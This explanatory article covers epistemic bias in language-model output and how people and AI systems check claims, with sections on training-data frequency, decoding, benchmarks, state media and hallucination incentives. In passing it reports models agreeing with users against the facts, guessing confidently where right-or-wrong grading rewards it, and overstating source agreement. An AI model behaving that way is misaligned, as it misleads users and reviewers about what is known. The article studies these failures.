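# Epistemic bias in AI-generated content and how human-AI teams validate knowledge

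## What epistemic bias and knowledge validation mean

Epistemic bias in AI-generated content is a systematic tilt in what an AI system presents as true, certain, relevant or settled. "Epistemic" means "to do with knowledge". These systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People use them to answer factual questions, draft reports and summarise documents. The resulting claims need knowledge validation, which means deciding whether the evidence supports a claim well enough to accept, use or publish it. This increasingly falls to human-AI teams, made up of one or more people and AI systems that produce or check claims together.

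On 29 August 2012 the New Zealand parliament voted on the first reading of a bill to let same-sex couples marry. The first count was 78 in favour, but party whips had forgotten to cast two proxy votes, and the corrected count was 80. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, found 78 on a blog and 80 on a news site, and none of the 32 language models they tested gave both. Suppose someone writing a history of the bill asks an AI system for the number, and it answers that 78 members voted in favour. A colleague reviewing the draft searches for the figure, finds the blog post and approves the text. The draft now contains a real but superseded figure, and its readers have no hint that another one exists.

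### Systematic tilt and random error

The distinction between bias and random error comes from measurement. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement. The rest is random error. The JCGM defines an instrument's bias as the average of repeated readings minus a reference value. A scale that shows 1,004, 998, 1,001 and 997 grams for a one-kilogram weight has random error but no bias, since the readings average 1,000. If the scale shows 1,020 every time, it has a bias of 20 grams, which can't be detected just by repeating the measurement.

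Language models allow a similar test because they normally pick words with some randomness and can answer the same question differently on different runs. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take a model's most probable answer and then draw 15 more at random. If the first answer is wrong and all the others mean the same thing (each answer must entail the other), they call it a self-consistent error. If the answers differ, the error is inconsistent. A person who asks again can see an inconsistent error because the answers disagree, but a self-consistent error produces the same wrong answer, which the person may well take as confirmation.

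Repeated errors and biased errors overlap only roughly. A model that answers 78 in eight runs out of ten and 80 in the other two still leans towards 78, even though an attentive user who repeated the question would become suspicious. And one persistent mistake about one vote is hardly a bias. The word fits best when errors lean the same way across many questions, for instance towards whichever account more web pages repeat. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), an article about experts who define specialist terms, uses "epistemic bias" in this broader sense. It defines the term as distortion in how a source represents and organises knowledge, and its main example is that language models overrepresent mainstream knowledge.

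### Biased compared with what

Anyone can test a scale against a one-kilogram weight. For an AI answer, people often disagree about what the weight should be.

Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, remarks how hard it is to find a consensus definition of bias for such systems, and offers one of his own. He starts from the dictionary sense, an inclination for or against something, and treats a model as a function that turns an input *a* into an output *o*. Write P(o) for the probability of each output when one ignores the input, and P(o|a) for its probability given the input. His first definition is then

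B = 1 / D( P(o|a) ‖ P(o) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The less the input moves the model away from its prior leaning, the larger B becomes. Suppose a model leans 90% towards "yes" on some kind of question and then receives a document that supports "no". If it only drops to 80%, D is about 0.044 (in natural logarithms) and B is about 22.5. If it drops to 10%, D is about 1.76 and B about 0.57. If it does not move at all, D is zero and B is infinite.

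A high B is no fault in itself. If the document is a forgery, the model that hardly moves is the better one. Resnik makes this point in general terms: prior leanings are everywhere, learning depends on them, and many are benign. So he shifts the question to what counts as harmful, and that requires a norm, a view about which information a system may properly use. His second formula compares a model's outputs with the outputs it would give without the information that the norm rules out. (The printed version takes the inverse here too, so that the score becomes infinite when the forbidden information has no effect at all. The plain divergence fits his description better.)

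Other definitions also need an outside standard. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a paper on reducing bias in model output, defines bias as a structured, repeatable deviation from a reference distribution of "intended, justified, or normatively fair responses". These three standards can conflict. For example, a developer may intend an answer that the evidence does not justify.

The verdict on the vote count depends on the standard used. Against parliament's corrected record, "80" is right and "78" is wrong. Pan and colleagues ask for every verified account, and by that standard either number alone is incomplete. Someone else might reasonably hold that a superseded count deserves no mention and that "80" alone is enough. Pan and colleagues also warn that an account with good public support may still reflect a source's mistake, so requiring completeness can reward a model for repeating an error. Each standard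 is defensible, so a claim that a model is biased means little until whoever makes it says which standard they are using.

### Bias about facts and bias against groups

In everyday talk about AI, "bias" usually means unfair treatment of social groups. Epistemic bias is different, and either can occur without the other. Whether a model outputs 78 or 80, for example, doesn't affect any social group. Unfair treatment can also rest on accurate statistics. Resnik gives three statements about nurses that he takes to be statistically true in present-day America: they work in healthcare, they tend to wear blue on the job, and they will probably wear a dress to a formal event. The first is true by definition, while the other two merely happen to be true. Using the statement about work clothes to guess who is a nurse does no harm. But assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be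 a nurse than a man in a suit would be objectionable in many settings, even if the statistics supported it.

The two often overlap. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* argues that language models favour the scientific paradigms of institutions in the Global North and underrepresent knowledge from the Global South. If so, the same omissions give readers a lopsided picture of a field and reduce the standing of particular groups of scholars.

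*Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) goes further and defines social bias in terms of knowledge. It draws on philosophers who hold that some propositions, such as "people are generally trustworthy", underlie ordinary reasoning even though nobody can prove them from evidence without circularity. To read someone's behaviour as a sign of trustworthiness, one must already assume that such signs are reliable. A person may still be entitled to accept such a proposition. On this view, social bias involves accepting a proposition without that entitlement. The account explains why social and epistemic bias can look so alike, but it leaves the hard part, deciding who is entitled to accept which propositions, to further argument.

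### The forms it takes

The New Zealand bill can illustrate the main forms of epistemic bias in AI text. The opening case shows omission of accounts, where the model gives one documented version and leaves out the other. Political slant would appear if a model described the debate by giving the supporters' reasons at length and the opponents' in half a line, or the reverse. This form is especially hard to identify because no official record settles how much space each side deserves. Unwarranted confidence appears in tone and stated certainty, as when a model gives "78" without qualification even though its answers vary from run to run.

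Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's view at the expense of accuracy. If a user writes "it was 78, wasn't it?", the model may say yes even if it would have answered 80 to a neutral question. Finally, a summary can distort an accurate source. The August vote was the first of three readings, and the bill passed the last in April 2013. A summary stating that parliament legalised same-sex marriage in August 2012 presents the first vote as the final one, even if every number in it is correct.

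### How a model comes by its answers

These tilts can enter at several points, so it helps to know roughly how developers build a model and how it produces an answer.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus, and training rewards it for assigning high probability to what people wrote. The objective contains no separate term for truth. Resnik concludes that a model trained this way has no basis for telling apart a matter of meaning, a harmless regularity and an objectionable one, since it encounters all three as patterns in text. He admits that he has no proof that models fail to encode these distinctions somewhere. It is safer to say that the objective doesn't require models to make these distinctions, and that it can reward a frequent falsehood as much as a frequent truth.

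Preference tuning comes afterwards. People or other AI systems rate or rank the model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the original model further to favour answers likely to score well. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model, because otherwise training can produce gibberish that scores highly. In Resnik's view, this replaces biases absorbed from an enormous number of writers with biases inferred from a much smaller number of raters. Tuning is probably more useful than that suggests, because raters can also mark down plain errors, but they reward answers they like and do not always know which are true.

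Retrieval happens later still, when a user asks a question. The system fetches documents and gives them to the model as sources, so the answer need not rely on what the model retained from training. The model's instructions also affect the answer. *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting evidence, includes a prompt that tells the model to attribute information to its documents, hedge where they vary and acknowledge conflicting viewpoints. Even a model that follows such instructions perfectly can only report disagreements among the documents it has. If the search returns only the blog post, the model will answer 78 and cite the post.

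Calibration is how closely a finished system's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration does not remove errors, but it helps reviewers decide which answers to check most carefully.

### Validation, step by step

Validation must start with a definite claim. "78 members voted for the bill at its first reading" is much easier to check than "The bill had strong support". The reviewer then gathers evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it, or is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, the reviewer should suspend judgement by answering "I don't know". Acceptance is a separate, practical decision about whether to use or publish the claim. An editor may hold back a claim that is probably true out of caution, or print an unchecked one in a hurry.

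The colleague in the opening case made the mistake at the evidence step, by stopping at the first source that agreed. Pan and colleagues checked evidence more strictly when they built their test questions. An AI model first confirmed that the original documents supported each answer. A second AI system with web access then searched separately for evidence for each competing answer, under instructions to reject pages that repost one another. Human reviewers read the documents and the new evidence, and removed questions where, for example, two sources were about different people. These checks and the removal of duplicates left 1,094 of 8,254 candidate questions. Searching for each answer separately would have prevented the colleague's mistake, because the colleague looked only for 78.

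Fluent wording can also mislead readers. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the name "Epistemia" for the condition in which people judge a claim by how plausible it sounds instead of evaluating the evidence. The paper distinguishes this from over-trust in machines, on the grounds that trust requires an agent that could deserve it and a language model is not one. That argument seems doubtful, because people rely on thermometers without treating them as agents, and such reliance is sensible or foolish depending on how accurate the thermometer is. Even if the argument fails, the paper's description of how people judge fluent text still holds.

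Who does the checking varies, and three arrangements are common.

In the simplest human-AI team, the AI writes and a person checks. The person has the AI's text and any sources they look up, but nothing shows them where the errors are.

In another, an AI helps the person check a claim. It might offer a verdict, highlight doubtful passages or collect evidence, but the person still decides. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes the hope behind such teams, which is that people and machines have complementary skills and perform better together than either does alone. Whether they do depends on how the person responds when the AI's advice is wrong.

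A second AI can also do the checking, with people setting the rules and perhaps auditing a sample. This is quick and cheap, but the checker has its own biases. *BiasScope* (2026) lists several known among AI judges, including preferences for false precision, explanations that add nothing, and familiar formatting. Much the same surface features persuade hurried human readers. Using the same AI to produce and check an answer is worse. Resnik mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a court case it had invented was real.

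Real projects mix these arrangements. Pan and colleagues had one AI model write the questions, then used AI and people to vet them. The model that wrote the questions later graded the answers, and human annotators checked part of the grading.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is in the reviewer, whereas the biases described so far are in the text. It is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists studied it in aviation and healthcare long before language models existed. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a substitute for vigilant information seeking. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when an AI assistant tells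 the colleague that 78 is correct and the colleague agrees. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the assistant highlights two doubtful dates in the draft but not the vote count, and the colleague checks only the dates.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) adds a distinction based on what the person knew. In weak automation bias, the person follows the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In strong automation bias, the person knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway. A reviewer who approves the figure 78 without opening the parliamentary record shows the weak kind, while one who approves it after reading "80" there shows the strong kind. The two kinds plausibly need different remedies, since a reminder to look things up won't help someone who has already done so. The weak kind also resembles what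 other researchers call complacency. Romeo and Conti use "automation bias" and "complacency" interchangeably, noting that the literature is divided over whether they are two phenomena or one.

The term also appears in the European Union's AI Act. The Act's provision on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems be able to stay aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on output. This wording is broader than the psychologists' definition because it also covers relying automatically on an answer that happens to be right. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated in October 2026, the law already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028.

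Reviewers can also err by dismissing correct output. Romeo and Conti treat over-reliance and under-reliance as two forms of badly calibrated trust, where well-calibrated trust matches what the system can do. A reviewer who rejects every AI answer will never approve a wrong one but will also discard every correct one, so evaluations need to measure how often reviewers accept correct outputs as well as how often they catch wrong ones.

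## How training data favour some accounts over others

Pretraining teaches a model how often people wrote each thing, and this gives common accounts their first advantage. Suppose 100 documents in a corpus contain the words "the number of members who voted in favour was". In 90 of them account A comes next, and in 10 account B does. The model gives some probability q to A and 1 − q to B. For each document, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Averaged over the 100 documents, this is

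L(q) = −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where 0.9/q = 0.1/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.9 and a loss of about 0.33. A model that split its probability evenly would have a loss of 0.69, and one that put 99% on A would have 0.47. Training therefore pushes the model to copy the proportions in the corpus, so the best-scoring model gives A 90% even if A is a superseded figure.

Documents word the same fact in many ways, and developers remove duplicates, filter out pages they consider poor and repeat sources they trust, so a document's weight in training can differ from its weight on the web. Rare accounts may also influence the model less than their share of the data would suggest. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, explains that the expected training update from a fact is proportional to how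 often the fact occurs. Later updates from common material easily overwrite the few that a rare fact produces, and the model can lower its loss by learning a generic guess instead. The survey gives the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, for whom "peasant" is a safer prediction than the details of one life.

### What decoding adds

Decoding is the step that picks actual words from the model's probabilities. Its best-known setting is the temperature, T. For the two accounts, the chance that A comes out is

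P(A) = 0.9^(1/T) / (0.9^(1/T) + 0.1^(1/T))

At temperature 1, the chance of A is 90%, the same as in the corpus. At temperature 0.5, the exponent is 2, and the chance is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%. Always picking the most likely answer, usually called temperature 0, gives A 100% of the time. Even a 51 to 49 split in the model's probabilities becomes 100 to 0 at that setting, so someone who repeats the question can't tell whether the split was narrow or wide.

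Other settings remove rare answers altogether. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, account A fills the set alone and B can never appear, while with a threshold of 0.95 B survives with its 10%. Badhe and colleagues count this kind of truncation among the ways in which a model can fail to produce a fact that it has stored. (The arithmetic is exact only when the two accounts differ in a single word or number. Longer answers involve many such choices in a row.)

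To give both accounts instead of choosing one, a model has to write that sources disagree. If each document in the corpus states a single number as fact, the model has few examples of such statements to learn from.

### Questions with two documented answers

ElephantBench, released by Pan and colleagues in August 2026, measures how often models give both accounts when sources conflict. It starts from web pages that a standard quality filter would discard, because facts that rest on a handful of such pages get little exposure in training. An AI model sorted the pages by topic, and a name-matching program linked pages across topics. The AI model then read each candidate pair in full and marked a conflict only where the two pages gave incompatible values for the same attribute of the same subject. Pan and colleagues sampled 4,127 conflicts, and a second AI model wrote two questions for each,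 one naming the subject and one describing it through clues. The 1,094 questions that survived vetting cover only 402 conflicts.

The models answered from memory, without documents or web search. Their instructions asked for every value they recalled if reputable sources differed, so a wish to be brief does not explain a single answer. The grading has three outcomes. In complete recall (C) the response contains all the verified accounts and no wrong one. In partial recall (P) it contains at least one verified account but not all, again with nothing wrong. Everything else is failed recall (F). Conditional completeness is then

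K = C / (C + P)

which is the share of complete answers among those where the model knew at least one account and made no error. Kimi-K3, the best of the 32 models, had a C of 52.4%, a P of 45.3% and an F of 2.4%, which makes K about 53.7%. It nearly always knew an answer, and a little under half the time it gave just one of the two.

Larger models recall more, but much of the gain is one-sided knowledge. In the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) cut failed recall from 81% to 8.5%. Complete recall rose from 1.7% to 32%, but partial recall rose more, from 17% to 59%. One-sided knowledge is better than ignorance for most users, but it makes a reviewer's work harder, because a search will turn up a real source for a one-sided answer.

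Letting a model reason before it answers raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol but slightly lowered it for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models. One of these two gave both 1817 and 1818 as Frederick Douglass's birth year when it answered directly, but with reasoning it gave only 1818 and added that biographies and official records "consistently confirm" that year.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 changed complete recall by less than half a percentage point in four models. This fits the arithmetic above, since temperature affects which of two numbers a model outputs, and ElephantBench gives the same partial credit for either.

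Pan and colleagues counted the documents in a public corpus that support each account, excluding those they had used to write the questions. They then estimated how each count affected recall, holding the other fixed. An increase of one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) in documents supporting the more common account was associated with 10 points less failed recall and 14 points more partial recall. The same increase for the rarer account was associated with 15 points more complete recall and 15 points less partial recall. More documents supporting the common account seem to help a model know the fact at all, but whether it also knows the rarer account seems to depend on how many documents support that account.

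These counts are a proxy for each model's training data. Most developers do not disclose their corpora, and a document that is rare in the public corpus may have appeared many times, or never, in a particular model's training data. The estimates are also associations, since an account with many supporting documents may differ in other ways, for instance by having attracted articles that discuss the disagreement itself.

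That last factor probably matters a good deal, judging by individual questions. When asked for the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic, 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and 100 million, a range that histories of the pandemic routinely discuss. When asked for the founding year of Grameen Bank, the Bangladeshi microcredit lender, none gave both 1974 and 1976. Models seem better at repeating a known controversy than at combining two conflicting pages. Across the benchmark, complete recall averaged 39% where accounts differ because people measured or estimated something in different ways, and 18% where two reports simply contradict each other.

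Some of the omissions are harmless. One question is about the sentence an Italian court gave the designers Domenico Dolce and Stefano Gabbana for tax evasion. One report gives a jail term of a year and eight months, the other a suspended term of 20 months. The terms are the same length, and the first report apparently just left out the suspension. A model that answers "suspended" gets only partial credit, although its answer is arguably the better one. The benchmark therefore overstates, by an unknown amount, how often models leave out something a reader needs.

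### Political content

Accounts favoured by prolific writers appear in more training documents, and those writers may lean one way politically. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the published training data of the OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia model families. Two AI classifiers labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. In two datasets used for later tuning, the ratios were 4.5 and 6.3 to one. The true ratios may be higher, because the classifiers missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones.

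The team then put 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, in 72 versions and 30 times per version. They scored the model's support on eight issues, such as migration and social welfare. Another classifier scored the training documents on the same issues. The correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data averaged 0.88.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each rests on eight points and the one for Pythia, 0.66, was not statistically significant. The pretraining corpora are also so closely correlated with one another (0.96 on average) that a model's scores would probably match another family's corpus about as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that the link has not been shown to be causal. A surplus of left-leaning documents also does not mean that a model gets facts wrong, and Ceron and colleagues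 decline to argue that an equal split would be the right standard.

### State media in the corpus

Training one model on different texts and comparing the results gives better evidence of cause. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies of whether governments that control the press also influence AI output, and one of them uses this method. The other five show what material the corpora and models contain, or compare the answers of finished models.

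In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a large public web corpus, for Chinese state media. They compared five-word sequences in the corpus with state-scripted news articles and with texts from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app. They matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the match rate reached 24%. This rate matters more than the overall one because these documents are the most likely to shape an answer about a leader.

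The second study tested whether commercial models had learned such material. Given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced the rest 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as for ordinary web text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, but it doesn't show which sites they came from, since other pages quote official slogans too.

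In the third study, the team tested for a causal effect by continuing the pretraining of Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on scripted state media, other state-controlled media, or ordinary web text from CulturaX. After 6,400 scripted documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer about Chinese politics in roughly 80% of Chinese-language comparisons with the original, where 50% would mean no change. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page on the study's companion website, adds that all three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, with scripted media having the largest effect. The rise from 50% to 80% therefore overstates the effect of scripting, because some of it comes from further training of any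 kind or from state material already in CulturaX. The gap between the results for scripted and ordinary text is a fairer measure.

The experiment shows that such text can change a model's answers. Its effect on commercial models is harder to determine, because they are trained on it alongside vast amounts of other text and then go through preference tuning.

In the fourth and fifth studies, the team tested whether commercial models show the pattern that the experiment would predict. They asked the same questions in Chinese and in English about Chinese leaders and institutions. Nine annotators, working blind, rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For individual models, Fortune (2026) reports shares from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in between. Prompts from real users gave the same pattern. The researchers controlled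 the language of the question, so the difference between languages is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Besides state scripting, Chinese and English text differ in many ways, including who writes it and what censors delete. State media can also reach an answer through retrieval, as Lin and Blachez (2026) found in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, where chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods more often in Mandarin than in English.

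The last study compares 37 countries whose dominant languages are each spoken mostly in one country. Across 6,051 prompts, models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English, but there was little difference for countries with a free press. Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with little press freedom also tend to differ in wealth and in how much text their people put online, and either could contribute to the result.

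The audited models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Opus 3, are now old, and the researchers have repeated the tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Model Audit*, another page on the companion site, shows more favourable answers in Chinese than in English for every commercial model tested. In *Cross-National Audit*, local-language answers are again more favourable where the press is less free. For this version, the researchers left out prompts that a model refused to answer, whereas in the original they judged refusals like any other response. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused a third of the prompts and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so their scores are based on rather different sets of questions.

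According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also complete more of the state-media phrases. The comparison between generations is shaky because the newer models could write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 64 for the older ones. The scoring accepts a near match anywhere in the output, so longer outputs have more chances to match. The newer models were also told to continue the text without comment. Comparing state-media phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model is more reliable because both kinds are tested the same way.

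These results can all occur without anyone trying to influence AI models. When a government fills the web with its own account for human readers and deletes others, it also changes how often each account appears in pretraining data. Waight and colleagues warn that states now have more reason to influence models deliberately in this way.

### Languages and regions

A model can also lack a fact because few people wrote it down in a form that ends up in training data. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish this problem from difficulty with a language. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. The team asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in those four languages and in English. If a model gives the correct Nigerian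 figure in English but not in Yorùbá, the problem is the language, but if it is wrong in all five languages, it probably never learned the figure.

Missing knowledge was the larger problem. Averaged over eight models, accuracy in English was 49% to 50% for the UK and the US but 20% for Nigeria. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on the Nigerian questions and by 22 to 24 points on the UK and US questions, where it had been higher to begin with. Allowing an English answer to a Yorùbá question raised accuracy by only about 2 points. Part of the language effect may arise because models split words from less common languages into many fragments, which, as Badhe and colleagues note, weakens what they learn from each word.

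Afolabi and colleagues argue that online prominence cannot explain the Nigerian gap, because models score about the same on the US and the UK although the US is far more present online. But both countries have plentiful statistics in English, and beyond some point more copies may add little, so their scores could be similar even if scarcity greatly lowers scores on Nigeria. They also rule out the age of the data, because models did no better on questions about Nigeria's 2006 census than on those about a 2024 survey. But only three questions concern that census, and the report on the 2024 survey, which supplies 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, came out in 2025, perhaps too late to be in some models' training data.

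Their explanation is that the figures sit in tables inside PDF reports, while training corpora consist mostly of running prose. Results from an extension to all 54 African countries fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 correctly answered 96% of the questions on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics. A test covering only capitals, leaders and landmarks would have found almost no errors.

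Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, report no clear geographic bias. They had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, and an AI checker compared each factual statement with Wikipedia. In GPT-5's English texts on rivers, Wikipedia supported 62% of the statements for the Americas, 55% for Africa and 45% for Europe. African disasters scored higher than those of any other region, though the set includes only 18 of them and no African cars. Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, had a much more consistent effect. GPT-5's score fell from 74% for the most popular rivers to 50% for the least popular, and a small Llama model's score fell from 58% to 25%.

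The two findings are compatible. Braslavski and colleagues excluded subjects with very short Wikipedia articles, which mostly removed places that few people write about. A model writing freely can also leave out facts it would get wrong, while NaijaFacts requires one particular number. Continents are also a coarse unit, and Braslavski and colleagues suggest that differences between countries may be larger. Geography probably matters mainly because it affects how much people have written about a place, and in what form.

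The same models scored lower in Chinese, averaging 21% to 42% across the three subjects, compared with 31% to 67% in English. Part of that gap comes from the checker, which marked 54% of a set of statements translated into Chinese as supported, while human judges had accepted 62%. Chinese Wikipedia also has less material to check against. Languages with little training text tend to have less complete reference works, so a low score in one of them may mean that the model lacks knowledge or that the checker couldn't find supporting text.

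## How training rewards confidence and agreement

A model that never learned Nigeria's fertility rate will often give a number instead of answering "I don't know", partly because of how developers train and test it. Pretraining makes some false statements likely even if every document in the corpus is true. Later, most tests give no credit for "I don't know", and the people who rate answers may favour those that agree with the user.

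### Errors from a perfect corpus

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood generated by a language model. In the paper's opening example, the researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the lead author, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Their argument compares producing true statements with recognising them. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the corpus with an equal number of random false ones and asks which are which. Any language model can act as the judge, by accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Write err for the share of falsehoods in what the model generates, and err_iiv for the share of statements it misjudges ("iiv" stands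 for "is it valid"). Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the corpus.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model learns to tell good spelling from bad, and err_iiv is small. If the corpus never mentions a stranger's birthday, the model has no pattern to infer it from. It can then tell right dates from wrong ones little better than chance, so err_iiv is close to one half and the model's error rate on such statements is close to 1. The term |V|/|E| barely lowers that rate, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one.

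To estimate how many facts are in this position, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, let sr be the share of N training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the training data. With a probability of at least 99%,

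err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/364 is about 0.005. If sr is 20% and N is 100 million, the next term is about 0.015, so a calibrated model gives a false date at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples that term is 0.118, and the guaranteed error rate drops below 8%. It would be a misreading to conclude that models get once-mentioned facts wrong. A model may memorise those perfectly well. They matter because their number indicates how many other facts the corpus never mentions.

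The theorem holds only if the right answers are random and independent of each other, each can be written in only one way, and the corpus contains no errors. New questions must also come up as often as they do in training. Birthdays nearly meet these conditions, but many facts don't. For example, a model can often infer the language of a newspaper from the town where it appears. Kalai and colleagues expect real corpora, with their mistakes and varied wording, to produce more errors than the bound.

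Calibration is the condition that matters most in practice. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it no longer matches the corpus, where people mostly state birthdays rather than say they don't know them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A system that used a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Developers could train a model to behave more like that after pretraining, which leaves the question of why finished models still guess.

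### What right-or-wrong grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks that developers use to compare models award points. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no points for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scale may score an honest "I don't know" below a helpful answer that contains false details.

Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. For example, suppose two models take a 100-question test and both know 60 of the answers. On the other 40 questions, each model's best guess is right a quarter of the time. One model guesses and scores 70 on average, while the other says "I don't know" 40 times and scores 60. The guessing model ranks higher on the leaderboard, although it gives about 30 wrong answers and the other model gives none.

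A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Choose a threshold t, and let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t). If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. (The paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) In the example of the two models, the guesser would drop from 70 points to −20, and the other would keep its 60.

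Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model that answers cautiously and one that guesses freely will each do well on some tests and badly on others, for reasons mostly unrelated to their knowledge. If the threshold is stated, a single model can do best on every test by adjusting when it answers. The researchers also want this change made to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because one more specialised hallucination test would have little influence alongside nine that reward guessing.

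The arithmetic is correct, but its importance for real models is less certain. Kalai and colleagues show that an incentive exists but don't measure its effect, because they didn't train the same model under two grading rules and compare the results. Benchmark scores are also not themselves a training signal, although developers partly rely on them to choose between versions of a model. And the incentive is to answer, not necessarily to sound certain, since a model that writes "probably 80" gets full marks if the answer is 80. Confident wording may come more from human ratings, if raters prefer it.

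Giving a model web search doesn't remove the incentive. When the search finds nothing definite, a guess still beats an abstention under right-or-wrong grading.

### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory. The instructions tell them that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another AI model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

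A correct answer adds a point to the net score and an incorrect one subtracts a point, so by the rule above the threshold is 50%. The instructions don't state this threshold. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will follow them faithfully and still lose points by not answering questions it had, say, a 70% chance of getting right.

The benchmark's best-known figure is its hallucination rate:

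hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

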